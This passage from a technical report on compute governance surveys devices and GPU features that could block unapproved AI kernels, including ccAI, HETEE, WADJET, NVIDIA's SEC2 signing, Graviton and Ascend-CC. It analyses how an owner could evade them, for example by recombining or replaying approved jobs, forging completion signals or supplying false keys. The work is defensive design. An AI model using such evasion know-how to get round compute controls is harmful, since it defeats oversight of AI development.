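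Encryption caused a larger slowdown in programs that exchange a lot of data with the host. Honeycomb encrypts all such transfers, which cut the peak round-trip speed from 10.63 to 2.20 GB per second. One test program, which copied 400 bytes between host and GPU 108,000 times, slowed down by 42%. A gate that reads unencrypted traffic avoids this overhead.

### What the proof leaves out

The validator checks that a kernel is safe to run alongside other programs, but not what the kernel computes. It wouldn't distinguish a kernel for training a banned model from one for editing photos. A gate could use the validator to support an approver's decision, for instance by ruling out memory errors that would let an approved kernel jump to other code, but the gate would still need a list of approved kernels.

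The validator rejects some harmless kernels. It cannot follow indirect accesses, in which a kernel reads a position from memory and uses it to find other data, so developers have to add a check inside the kernel for each one. In one test program, a single check caused most of a 19% slowdown. Moving it out of an inner loop would have eliminated the slowdown. The validator also rejects branches whose targets the kernel computes at run time. Mai and colleagues found these rare in practice, and developers can replace them with ordinary branches.

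Compilers can also produce code that the validator cannot interpret. In one program, the compiler merged a short piece of arithmetic into a single instruction that the validator did not understand, so Mai and colleagues had to rewrite the source code. They kept the validator simple, at about 12,000 lines, because a more powerful one would be harder to trust. The whole system has about 83,000 lines and removes the need to trust 1.5 million lines of Linux.

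Writing the preconditions was tedious but not difficult. NanoGPT needed 1,529 of them, and a script generated most of the routine ones for matrix multiplication. Getting PyTorch to use the validated kernels was harder, and Mai and colleagues modified the software underneath it instead. Someone approving kernels for a gate would face the same problem whenever a framework picked a version of a kernel that wasn't on the list.

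AMD publishes no specification for starting up the GPU that Mai and colleagues used for Honeycomb, so they recorded a normal startup, read the driver's source code and built a model of the permitted steps. Using the model, they found five bugs in AMD's driver, including two cases in which the driver switched on a hardware queue before setting all the queue's parameters. AMD's developers confirmed the bugs, and Linux has included the fixes since version 5.19.

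Outsiders can reconstruct rules precise enough to find real errors, but a gate that enforced those rules strictly would have refused the vendor's own driver until the fixes arrived. Mai and colleagues could also read AMD's driver, which designers of a gate for NVIDIA GPUs could not do because the code that writes the commands is closed.

### What a gate on the link can reuse

Several of these techniques do not need to run inside the host. A gate can check a private copy, analyse code once at load time, build simple commands itself and require explicit requests for page-table changes. Honeycomb made 41 comparisons in 0.04 microseconds, so enforcing limits on arguments would probably add little to a gate's estimated 1.75 microseconds per launch.

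The software systems get much of their information for free, however. The i915 driver calls its parser with the batch, its length and the engine that will run it. A gate has to work these out from traffic:

| What the checker needs | In a driver or hypervisor | In a gate on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Where the commands start and end | The submission call supplies it | Follow GP_PUT and the GPFIFO entries |
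| Which engine will run them | The submission call supplies it | Track the channel's runlist |
| What each address leads to | The driver or hypervisor assigned the memory | Rebuild the GPU page tables from traffic |
| Protection against later changes | Refuse to let the program write to the memory | Serve the GPU from the gate's own copy, or guard GPU memory |

Each item in the last column is another place where the state the gate tracks can differ from the GPU's actual state. The driver avoids some of these errors because it relies on arrangements it made itself, and a gate that rewrites launches would have part of the same advantage.

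The gate's main advantage is that the owner cannot simply remove it. The i915 and VC4 checks protect the operating system from programs, so an owner who controls the operating system can delete them. An owner who controls the hypervisor can likewise remove the checks in gVirt and GPUvm. Honeycomb is designed to withstand a hostile operating system and hypervisor, but it relies on virtual machines protected by the CPU. In the prototype, Mai and colleagues had not yet turned on that protection for the virtual machine containing the GPU's driver, because they had difficulty passing the GPU through to it.

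## What have hardware devices placed on the link achieved?

Since 2019, researchers have built several security devices that sit between the host and the accelerator. Most of them protect a cloud customer's data from the cloud operator, which is a different task from controlling what the customer runs.

The most complete of these devices is ccAI, which Wang and colleagues designed for accelerators without confidential computing features. A TEE in the CPU protects the customer's rented virtual machine, and ccAI extends this protection across the link to the accelerator. Wang and colleagues assume that the adversary controls the host's operating system and hypervisor and can tap the PCIe bus. They announce in their conference slides that a ccAI product is already out.

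### How ccAI handles a packet

The device is an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA that works as a PCIe switch. It connects the server's PCIe port to the accelerator, so every packet between the two passes through it.

The FPGA compares each packet's header with two tables of rules. The first table weeds out packets from unauthorised senders, and its last rule blocks whatever the earlier rules did not match. The second table looks at the packet type, the sender, the receiver and the address range, and selects one of four actions:

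| Action | Typical packets |
|---|---|
| Block | Requests from other virtual machines, the host's own software or other devices |
| Encrypt or decrypt, and check integrity | User data, model weights and results |
| Check integrity only | Commands, register values and model code that is not secret |
| Pass unchanged | Interrupts and reads of status information |

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the FPGA treats writes from the protected virtual machine to accelerator addresses 0x1000–0x5000 as data, so it decrypts them. Writes from the same machine to 0x8000–0x9000 count as commands, and the FPGA only checks that nobody has altered them. Each rule takes 32 bytes, and the prototype reserves 4 KB for both tables, so they hold at most 128 rules.

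The virtual machine also needs helper software, which Wang and colleagues call the Adaptor. This operating system module of about 2,100 lines finds the data the driver is about to send, encrypts it and places it in a buffer for transfer. The application, CUDA and the GPU driver need no changes. The Adaptor also loads the filter's rules, encrypted so that the host cannot change them on the way.

Data travels unencrypted between the FPGA and the accelerator, so Wang and colleagues seal both in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. A security module reads the sensors at intervals and includes their status in a signed report that the customer can request. When a task ends, the FPGA resets the accelerator to clear its memory, caches and registers.

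### What the ccAI tests measured

Wang and colleagues ran ccAI with five accelerators from three vendors: an A100 and two other NVIDIA GPUs, an Enflame S60, and a Tenstorrent N150d. ccAI increased the time for a single request by 0.34% to 2.40%. Two of the accelerators had too little memory for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, so they ran a smaller model instead.

The most detailed tests used Llama-2 on the A100:

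| Measurement | Added time |
|---|---|
| Whole response, one request of 64 to 2,048 tokens | 0.05–0.71% |
| Whole response, 1 to 12 requests of 128 tokens at once | 0.50–1.53% |
| Whole response, 24 to 96 requests of 128 tokens at once | 5.15–5.67% |
| Time to the first token, all tests | 0.60–6.13% |

The low figures for single requests are encouraging for a gate. All the GPU's commands had to cross the FPGA, and launch delays matter most when few requests run together. But Wang and colleagues did not time individual launches. They also tested only text generation, so the effect on training is unknown.

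Bandwidth is another limit. The fastest link Wang and colleagues tested carries about 32 GB per second in each direction, half as much as an H100's. Compared with an unprotected system on the same link, ccAI's overhead for a 512-token request rose from 0.68% to 4.55% when they halved the speed of each lane. It was 4.45% when they also halved the number of lanes. Among nine language models, the highest overhead was 4.76%, for a 32-billion-parameter model, and they partly attribute the higher overhead of large models to the prototype's bandwidth. Each FPGA in the prototype serves only one accelerator and one virtual machine.

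An improved version of ccAI cut response times by 87% to 90%. In the earlier version, the Adaptor had to ask the FPGA for the address and size of each transfer, and it sent a notification whenever it finished encrypting a small piece of data. Now the FPGA writes these details in batches to the virtual machine's memory, and the Adaptor sends one notification for a whole region. The improved version also uses the CPU's encryption instructions and spreads the work over more CPU threads. The tests do not separate the effect of batching from that of faster encryption, but Honeycomb's launch delay had a similar cause.

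ccAI's FPGA design uses 218,600 look-up tables, the small building blocks of an FPGA's logic. About 80% of them are in the circuits that encrypt data and check integrity, and only 5% are in the packet filter. A gate that reads unencrypted traffic could leave out much of the encryption, but it would need a command decoder, copies of the GPU page tables and a record of approved code, none of which ccAI has. ccAI's size is therefore a poor estimate of the size of such a gate.

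### Why the filter cannot approve kernels

ccAI classifies packets by header and address, so it can detect a write to a command area but can't identify which kernel a command will start.

Suppose the virtual machine launches an approved matrix multiplication and then a forbidden kernel. Both sets of commands come from the same sender and use the same address range, so ccAI applies the same rule to both. Both also pass the integrity check, because the virtual machine holds the key. That check shows only who sent the commands and that nobody changed them on the way. ccAI also checks certain register values, such as the address of the accelerator's page table, but it goes no further in judging a command's content.

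An equally important difference is that Wang and colleagues trust the software in the virtual machine, including the driver and the Adaptor, whereas a governance gate has to distrust it. Under ccAI, an owner could load rules that let everything through. In their security analysis, Wang and colleagues do not cover this case, and they argue from the design rather than report attacks on the prototype.

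A gate could still reuse several parts of ccAI:

| Part of ccAI | Use in a gate | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | Block other devices and direct writes to GPU memory that would bypass the command checks | The approver sets the rules, not the owner |
| Circuits that separate a packet's header from its contents and rejoin them | Inspect or replace commands | Add a decoder that follows commands across packets |
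| Accelerator reset | Begin tracking the GPU from a known state | Reset the GPU whenever the gate starts or loses track |
| Sealed chassis | Make it harder to remove the gate | Disable the accelerator after tampering, as well as reporting it |
| Batched exchanges | Avoid making the host wait | Treat everything the host reports as a claim to check |

Even a perfect record of the traffic might not reveal how the accelerator is configured. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* that a cloud operator can change an accelerator's configuration through its firmware, for example by partitioning an A100. They conclude that watching the bus is not enough, and that the device must start from verified firmware and settings, which nobody may change afterwards. A gate would need the same guarantee because its decoder has to match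 the GPU's actual behaviour.

Similar filters could go inside the chip's package. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes monitors, in the layer that connects several small chips in one package, that drop requests to forbidden addresses and return an error. Such a filter would be harder to remove than a device in a slot, but the chip's maker would have to build it. Gu and colleagues describe an on-chip filter already included in NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which blocks the host's access to most registers.

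### Moving the driver to the trusted side

HETEE (heterogeneous trusted execution environment) avoids the decoding problem by giving the GPU a different host. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a security controller that is a complete computer with its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. The controller runs the GPU driver and CUDA itself. A PCIe switch connects the controller, the host and the accelerators, and the controller configures the switch to hide accelerators doing protected work from the host.

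The host communicates with the controller only through a queue of tasks:

1. A configuration task requests a number and type of accelerators.
2. A command task delivers the program to run, for example CUDA code, in encrypted and signed form. The controller checks and decrypts the program, then starts it.
3. Data tasks deliver the inputs. The program launches its kernels from the controller, which encrypts the results and returns them to the host.

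In HETEE, the pushbuffers, doorbell writes and launch descriptors pass only between the controller and the GPU. The controller's own driver produces them, so nobody has to work out what they mean. HETEE resembles the strictest rewriting gate, except that the vendor's driver builds the commands.

Zhu, Hou and colleagues wanted to protect the customer's program, so the customer signs it. For governance, the controller would accept only programs the approver has signed. The approver could then examine a whole program, including the order of its kernels and any CUDA graphs it creates, without needing NVIDIA's private command format. But a program that accepts any model as input would act like an interpreter, so the approver would also have to limit what can arrive in the data tasks.

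A governance version would also have to drop HETEE's flexible use of accelerators. When protected work does not need a GPU, the controller can hand that GPU to the host, which may then run anything on it. If this feature remained, the owner could use the GPUs in the unprotected mode.

### What the HETEE prototypes tested

The controller in the 2019 prototype was an FPGA board with a 600 MHz ARM processor, for which Zhu, Hou and colleagues found no suitable GPU driver. The board decrypted and checked each task, then sent it back to the host, which ran the driver, CUDA and the AI framework TensorFlow as usual. The results therefore include the overhead of passing tasks through the board, but they do not show how well the central idea, running the GPU software on the controller itself, would work.

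With six image-recognition networks on an NVIDIA Tesla M40, throughput fell by an average of 12.34% for inference and 9.87% for training. The latency of one inference task rose by 121.4%. Copying tasks and results between the board and the host took 14.6% of the total time, and a full version of HETEE would avoid this copying. Without it, a task would still have taken roughly 1.9 times as long as on an unprotected server.

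HETEE slowed short tasks the most. AlexNet, a small network, ran at 60% of normal speed on one GPU with batches of 16 images. With four GPUs, an unprotected server processed 57% more images than with one, but HETEE stayed at 61% of the unprotected single-GPU speed. Zhu, Hou and colleagues estimated that the added hardware would cost $2,779 for a server with eight GPUs, about 4% of the price they give for eight V100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of the time.

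A later version, described in *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020), moved the driver again, this time to microservers that also run the AI software. These are small computers that the controller verifies at the start of a job and resets at the end. This left much less software on the controller. On the neural network ResNet152, throughput fell by at most 2.17% for inference and 0.95% for training.

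Dhar and colleagues object that verifying a microserver shows only that it started a signed operating system, not that the operating system has no vulnerabilities. They also note that HETEE more than doubled the running time of GoogleNet, another image network, and that applications need a special program to hand over code and data. Their own controller would occupy an estimated 0.46 square millimetres of a chip and adds an average overhead of 1.5% to 5%. But it relies on the customer's software in a CPU TEE, so for governance it has the same weakness as ccAI.

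### Simpler checks, but more to trust

HETEE's approach greatly simplifies the check but requires trusting far more software. Wu (2023) counts 1.79 million lines of code in AMD's GPU driver for Linux and 209,000 in the nouveau driver for NVIDIA GPUs. By comparison, ccAI adds about 3,100 lines to each virtual machine. A controller for NVIDIA GPUs would also have to run the closed part of NVIDIA's driver, which outsiders cannot audit. This conflicts with Petrie and Aarne's aim of a guarantee processor small and open enough for rival states to inspect.

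Comparing line counts exaggerates the disadvantage, because the owner cannot call the driver directly. They could exploit a bug in it only through the task queue or an approved program's inputs. A decoding gate has less code, but the owner can send it any command they can construct.

The approach is harder on developers, who would have to package their work as whole tasks and could no longer launch one operation at a time from the host when working interactively in PyTorch. The controller would also need a fast processor, because the CPU is often already the bottleneck in eager mode and a weak controller would leave the GPU idle.

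One possible compromise is to run the driver in a protected virtual machine whose software the approver has chosen. The gate would give its keys only to a machine that proves it is running this software, and a filter like ccAI's would block all other senders. The gate could then stay small. But the owner would physically possess the CPU, which ccAI's sealed chassis does not cover, and a successful attack on the CPU's TEE would defeat the scheme. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 51 systems for protecting accelerators and found that 42 also rely heavily on CPU TEEs. They consider large amounts of trusted code and poor compatibility the main obstacles to deployment.

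### Single-use approval for whole jobs

A November 2026 prototype comes closer to the governance setting because it treats the software that operates the accelerator as untrusted. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate between the processor and a matrix-multiplication accelerator on a single FPGA chip. The gate sits on the chip's internal bus, not on PCIe.

A job for this accelerator is a list of 12 register writes. They set the addresses of the inputs, weights and output, the matrix sizes and some settings, and the last one starts the run. A separate computer, the authority, encrypts the whole list and adds an authentication tag and a sequence number. The processor passes this package to the gate but lacks the key needed to change it. The gate accepts the job only if the tag is valid and the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before. It records the number, then makes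 the 12 writes itself. The processor has no other route to the accelerator's registers.

Holding back every write until the whole job has been checked prevents the owner from mixing parts of approved jobs. El-Hadedy simulated gates that check and forward each write separately. In 8,000 of 11,000 attempts to combine two approved jobs, the simulated accelerator started with settings that nobody had approved. When the gate held back whole jobs, none of the attempts released any writes. A GPU gate faces the same risk if it releases part of a launch before checking the rest.

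On the actual chip, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs from a small language model and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved, for all possible inputs, that the gate's circuit writes nothing unless the decryption unit reports a valid tag and the sequence number is new. The proof holds however the decryption unit behaves, so it doesn't show that the unit checks tags correctly. The evidence for that comes from standard test vectors and the hardware tests. The gate's guarantee also holds only if the owner cannot reset or reprogram the FPGA.

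Starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, mostly because the processor had to load the longer package into the gate. The extra time was 0.5% to 1.4% of a job's running time. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to seal and deliver each job.

Single-use approval would prevent the replay that a cache of approved GPU commands allows, and an approver could use it to limit how often a workload runs. But it would be impractical for individual GPU launches. At 50,000 launches per second, the authority would have to seal 50,000 packages per second, and starting them at 13 microseconds each would take 65% of a processor core's time. For a service that launches 85 CUDA graphs per second, the extra 10 microseconds per launch would add less than 0.1%.

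WADJET's accelerator is also much easier to control than a GPU because it always performs the same operation, so a list of addresses and sizes fully describes what it will do. El-Hadedy's gate fixes those addresses but does not protect the data stored there. On a GPU, one of the addresses would lead to the kernel's code, and the owner could replace that code without invalidating the approval.

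## Can the GPU itself verify signed commands?

El-Hadedy had to build WADJET's check around an accelerator that had none. NVIDIA's recent GPUs already contain a processor, SEC2, that checks a MAC on some commands before it runs them. It does this in confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100. Gu and colleagues pieced together the mechanism by adding logging code to the open parts of NVIDIA's driver.

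Confidential computing mode protects a cloud customer's virtual machine and GPU from the host they run on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU guards the virtual machine's memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a firewall on the GPU closes off a protected region, which can cover about 90% of the GPU's memory. Data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU through staging buffers in host memory. Anyone who controls the host can read these buffers, so the driver inside the virtual machine encrypts or signs what it puts there.

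The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret at startup and derive the keys for this from it, 44 in all on an H100. The copy engines, which encrypt and decrypt data as they move it, use 32 of them. SEC2 has six, with separate keys for signing and encryption, and the GPU's system processor has the other six.

### How signed commands set up the launch channels

Gu and colleagues could follow the signed commands most closely in NVIDIA's memory-management driver, which moves pages between host and GPU and updates the GPU page tables. This driver normally keeps its pushbuffers in memory that both sides can reach. In confidential mode, the host could tamper with any such memory, so the driver uses SEC2 to build a set of channels inside the protected region:

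1. The driver opens one SEC2 channel. The channel's GPFIFO ring, GP_PUT and pushbuffer are all in a staging buffer, unencrypted, but the driver adds a MAC to the commands.
2. SEC2 checks the MAC and runs the commands. They create rings and pushbuffers in protected memory for 16 work launch channels, each paired with a confirmation channel.
3. Another signed batch loads the parts of each channel's schedule that never change.

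After this, the driver can submit work through the 16 pairs without sending each batch to SEC2. The copy engines do the checking instead. They use AES-GCM, so they detect altered data when they decrypt it.

### The decrypt and run pushes

NVIDIA calls a batch of commands a push. A work launch channel alternates between two of them. The "decrypt" push is always the same, while the driver writes a new "run" push for each piece of work. Suppose the driver wants to change some page-table entries:

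1. The driver writes the commands for the change, encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer.
2. It writes a run push with the details of those commands, encrypts that as well and puts it in a staging buffer.
3. The decrypt push, already in protected memory, brings in the run push and decrypts it there.
4. The run push decrypts the commands into protected memory. It then sets up the GPFIFO entry and GP_PUT of a channel on another copy engine, which makes the page-table change.
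5. The run push moves the confirmation channel forward by one step. The confirmation channel moves the work launch channel's GP_PUT forward by two, past the next decrypt push and the next run push.

The confirmation channel is needed because the host can no longer write to GP_PUT in protected memory, so the GPU has to reset the cycle itself. Each channel also reports its progress with an encrypted semaphore, which the driver reads from a staging buffer.

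### What the host can still change

The two kinds of channel have different protection:

| Part | SEC2 channel | Work launch and confirmation channels |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Readable, with a MAC | Encrypted in staging buffers, or already in protected memory |
| GPFIFO and GP_PUT | Unprotected | In protected memory |
| Completion semaphores | Unprotected | Encrypted |

An attacker on the host could change the SEC2 channel's GPFIFO or GP_PUT to point SEC2 at a different pushbuffer. Based on their analysis of the design, Gu and colleagues conclude that SEC2 would detect altered commands, but that the attacker could still disturb the order of execution, much as with the exposed pointers in the system processor's message queues. This suggests that an admission check should cover a command's place in the sequence as well as its contents, as WADJET's does with its sequence number.

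The semaphores are exposed because SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it. An attacker could therefore forge a signal that SEC2 had finished. A gate should not rely on such signals, because a forged one might cause it to let the host overwrite a kernel's code while the kernel was still running.

### The closed CUDA path

All of this concerns memory management. CUDA's closed user-space driver submits ordinary kernel launches, and Gu and colleagues could not trace how. They intercepted its calls to an encryption library and found that it obtains its own signing and encryption keys for SEC2, along with keys for the copy engines. This suggests a similar arrangement for launches. They speculate that the driver encrypts the launch descriptor and the kernel's arguments, and that a security processor such as SEC2 fetches and checks them just before the launch.

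NVIDIA could add a check in SEC2 to approve each CUDA launch if every launch passes through it. But if SEC2 only sets up channels and the copy engines handle the rest, that check would miss the individual launches.

In either case, the current MAC, like ccAI's integrity check, verifies who sent a command but not whether anyone approved the kernel. An owner who controls the virtual machine can take the keys from the driver and sign a launch of any kernel. Meeting the SL5 requirement for signed kernels would therefore require a further check.

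### What a gate sees on an encrypted link

Confidential mode blocks some of the routes a gate would otherwise have to monitor, including direct writes to protected GPU memory and access to most registers. When Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16 MB register space, 7.94% of locations returned a value in normal mode and 0.02% in confidential mode. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do.

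But the gate also can no longer read the encrypted commands, so it can't decode a launch or hash a kernel. It can't cleanly remove a command either. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each end of an encrypted channel counts messages and uses its count in the decryption. If the gate dropped one message, the counts would no longer match and the GPU would reject the next one.

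Leaving confidential mode off would avoid the problem but expose model weights to anyone who taps the link. If the mode stays on, the gate could hold the keys, decrypt a copy of the traffic, and inspect it as before. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025), in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, measured a peak of 3.03 GB per second on an H100 in this mode. A circuit that decrypts 16 bytes per cycle at 250 MHz could keep up, since it handles 4 GB per second.

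However, the gate needs to get the keys from the GPU, or proof from the GPU that they are correct, because the owner could supply a false key. With AES-GCM, someone who knows two keys can construct a message that passes the authentication check under both but decrypts to different contents under each. An owner could try to use such a message to make the gate decrypt one set of commands and the GPU another.

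The gate could also **act as the endpoint**. It would carry out the key exchange with the GPU, so the owner's driver would never have the GPU's keys. The driver would send its commands to the gate, which would check them, encrypt them and pass them on. ccAI's FPGA already does the encryption part for accelerators that lack built-in encryption. NVIDIA's driver is designed to hold the keys, so it would need changes. The gate would also have to block any attempt by the owner to start a separate session with the GPU.

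### Link encryption with IDE and TDISP

Newer hardware can encrypt the PCIe link itself using Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which also detects changes to packets. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a protected virtual machine accepts a device as trusted. Once accepted, the device can read and write the machine's protected memory directly, so the driver no longer has to encrypt data in software and copy it through a staging buffer.

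NVIDIA designed its Blackwell GPUs for this, but the feature has been slow to arrive. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as available with supported firmware and drivers, and in another as a future alternative. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver list only staging buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and more support is planned for later versions.

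A PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU has to let IDE traffic flow through. A gate that did the same could read each packet's destination but not the commands inside. It also could not replace a forbidden command with zeros, because the GPU would detect the change. To inspect the traffic, the gate would have to end the encrypted connection from the host and start a new one to the GPU.

That could be easier than working with today's confidential mode, because removing the link encryption would expose ordinary commands instead of data encrypted under dozens of separate keys. But the gate would have to decrypt at the full speed of the link. An H100-class link carries 64 GB per second in each direction, so each direction would need 16 of the circuits described above to decrypt and another 16 to re-encrypt. The host's CPU would also have to accept the gate as the other end of the connection,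 although TDISP is meant to assure the virtual machine that it is talking to the GPU.

### An approval tag checked on the GPU

Instead of intercepting commands, the gate could issue an approval tag for each permitted launch, and the GPU could refuse to start a kernel without one. The tag would be a second MAC, made with a key that the owner never has. The scheme could work as follows:

1. The GPU sends the gate a signed report on its firmware and settings. NVIDIA's GPUs can already produce such reports, with 64 measurements each. The gate checks that the firmware is a version that demands approval tags.
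2. The gate and the GPU agree on an approval key. The GPU accepts only a gate whose public key the approvers have authorised. The owner's driver sets up its own session keys as it does today.
3. The driver uploads a kernel in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts it into protected memory, locks the pages against changes and computes a digest of the code. It sends the digest and the address to the gate with a MAC, and the gate looks for the digest on its approved list.
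4. To launch the kernel, the driver sends the gate the commands, the launch descriptor and the arguments. If they pass, the gate returns a tag that covers all of them, together with the channel number and a counter.
5. The driver submits the launch with its tag. The GPU first copies everything the tag covers into protected memory and then checks the tag there, so the owner cannot change anything after the check. It starts the kernel only if the tag is valid and the counter has the expected value.

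The gate would no longer need to follow GP_PUT, rebuild page tables from traffic or reassemble split replies. A launch that reached the GPU by another route would lack a tag and fail. The model's weights and the user's data could stay encrypted all the way to the GPU, because the gate would only need to read the launches. The gate would still have to parse the launch descriptor well enough to decide whether to allow the launch.

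Computing the tag would take only about 0.3 microseconds at 250 MHz. A circuit that accepts 16 bytes per cycle would need 38 cycles to take in 340 bytes of commands and a 256-byte descriptor, and about 30 more to finish. The driver would also have to wait for the gate's reply, unless it requested tags ahead of time. A CUDA graph could have one tag for all its contents at upload and a short tag for each launch.

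Only NVIDIA could make the necessary changes, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The firmware would have to store the approval key, measure and lock code, keep the counters, and apply the check on every route to the compute engine. If CUDA launches bypass SEC2 after setup, NVIDIA would have to route them through SEC2 or build the check into the launch channels. It's unclear whether firmware alone could do this, since NVIDIA has not published how the hardware divides the work.

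The owner must also be unable to switch off the check. Currently, anyone who controls the host can change the confidential mode setting, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The new check would have to stay on regardless of that setting, and the GPU would have to reject older firmware that lacks the check.

A smaller change might be to use the MACs that the copy engines already check. If the gate held the keys for the work launch channels instead of the driver, only the gate could create command buffers that those channels would accept. But channels on the same copy engine share keys, with one set for user-space software and another for the operating system's part of the driver. The owner would need separate copy engines for data, and the gate would have to prevent data copies from overwriting commands or approved code.

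### Graviton's command processor

Parts of this scheme exist in research designs. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposes changing the GPU's command processor, which fetches commands from the channels and passes them to the engines. To set up a secure channel, a program supplies a public key. The command processor generates a key for the channel and encrypts it with that public key, so only the program can recover it. The command processor then decrypts and authenticates every command on the channel, and a counter prevents the host from dropping, repeating or reordering commands.

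Graviton also has a command that returns a digest of chosen pages in GPU memory, with a MAC. Its software uses the command to confirm that a decryption kernel reached the GPU intact. A gate could use the same command to identify a kernel without seeing the upload. But Graviton lets any program create a channel with its own key, so for governance the GPU would have to reject every channel the gate had not created.

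The command processors of real GPUs were not programmable, so Volos and colleagues emulated the new commands in software on an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black. Each secure launch took 9.2 microseconds longer, including 3 microseconds for decryption in the emulator. They estimated that a hardware engine would cut the decryption time to about 0.03 microseconds. In tests with a small image-recognition network, which runs many short kernels, the engine would have reduced the overhead of isolation and command checking from 35–41% to 5–7%. Total overheads, including encrypted data transfers, ranged from 17% to 33% across three programs.

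### Ascend-CC's task sequences

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) changed the firmware of a real accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A. Its host software turns a model into a queue of tasks, each containing the address of the program it will run. A hostile host could reorder the tasks or point one at a different program.

To prevent this, the model's provider encrypts each program with its own MAC and computes another MAC over the whole sequence. The host loads the programs and reports their addresses to the user who supplies the data. The user returns one MAC over the list of addresses and another that confirms the provider's sequence.

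When the host requests that the accelerator start, the firmware first removes the host's access to the accelerator's memory and task queue. It then compares the addresses in the queue with the user's MAC, decrypts the programs, and checks each program and their order. It decrypts the model's weights and runs the tasks only after these checks. Because the firmware locks the memory before the checks, the host cannot change a task between checking and execution.

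This is close to an approval tag for a whole model, and it addresses composition attacks because it fixes the order of operations. An approver could sign the sequence in place of the model's provider and the user. But the MAC on the queue covers the addresses of the programs and not those of their data. Separate memory rules keep the weights and inputs from leaking. An approver who cared about how a kernel was used would want the tag to cover its arguments too.

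The checks added less than 0.1% to inference time in most tests with Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. With the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, the overhead was 16% for 50 input tokens and 0.91% for about 2,000. Loading GPT-Neo took 50–71% longer. These overheads suit a service that loads a model once and runs it many times. Eager mode would require far more frequent signing.

Dhar and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, were able to modify the Ascend firmware. Outsiders cannot modify an NVIDIA GPU's firmware, so the design is evidence that firmware can perform such checks, but not that NVIDIA's hardware could do so without changes.

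### What confidential mode costs

No study has timed SEC2's check separately, but several have measured confidential mode as a whole. Yang and colleagues ran a range of CUDA programs on an H100 with and without it:

| Measurement | Average effect of confidential mode | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| CPU time for a launch | 1.42 times as long | 5.31 times |
| Copies | 5.80 times as long | 19.69 times |
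| Time a launched kernel waits to start | 2.32 times as long | – |
| Running time of the kernel itself | 0.48% longer | – |

The figure for running time covers kernels that use ordinary copies. When NVIDIA's software moved pages automatically, kernels took on average 5.3 times as long with confidential mode off and 189 times as long with it on, both compared with ordinary copies and the mode off. The memory-management driver moves these pages through its encrypted channels, so programs that rely on automatic movement would be a poor match for confidential mode.

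Yang and colleagues attribute the slower launches mainly to the CPU's TEE, which has to call on the host's software when the driver communicates with the GPU. The copies are slow because the CPU has to encrypt the data. They peaked at 3.03 GB per second, just below the 3.36 GB per second at which one CPU core could encrypt. Little of this overhead therefore seems to come from checks on the GPU, and a gate that encrypted in hardware could avoid some of it.

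Large batches hide much of the delay. Across six image-recognition networks, training took 31% longer on average with 64 images per batch and 6.7% longer with 1,024. For text generation, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a measurable slowdown but did not separate the effects of transfers, computation and scheduling.

Newer software has reduced the overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that confidential mode still adds overhead to every kernel submission, but that the total was under 1% on a single GPU with full CUDA graphs and patched software. A large mixture-of-experts model ran about 3.6% slower at realistic output lengths, mostly because of encrypted traffic between GPUs.

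An approval tag would add to the same delay per submission. Graviton's emulated delay of 9.2 microseconds is close to the 10 that WADJET adds, so the effect would likewise be negligible for a service that launches whole CUDA graphs, but severe in eager mode if the host waited for each launch.

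## Which links would have to be covered?

Approval tags would work whichever way a launch reached the GPU, but only NVIDIA could add them. A separate gate has to cover every connection that can carry commands or code to the GPU. On the A40 server that Yan and colleagues studied, the CPU controlled the GPU over PCIe, so a gate on that link could receive everything the host sent. Newer systems have more connections, and on some of these systems the CPU can reach the GPU's memory without using PCIe.

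### What each connection can carry

Kernel code is ordinary bytes in memory, so any link that can write to GPU memory can deliver it. The same is true of pushbuffers and GPFIFO entries when they are in GPU memory. The doorbell is a register, which the CPU reaches over PCIe through BAR0, the address range for the GPU's registers. A separate range, BAR1, maps to the GPU's memory.

| Connection to the GPU | Kernel code | Queue entries and commands | Doorbell writes |
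|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe from the CPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVLink-C2C from an NVIDIA CPU | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| PCIe from a network card or drive | Yes | Yes, if the queue is in memory the device can write | Possibly |
| NVLink from another GPU | Probably | Probably, if the queue is in GPU memory | Not documented |

NVIDIA's documentation mostly describes these connections as ways to move data. The entries for code and commands follow from which memory each connection can write to.

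### Network cards and storage

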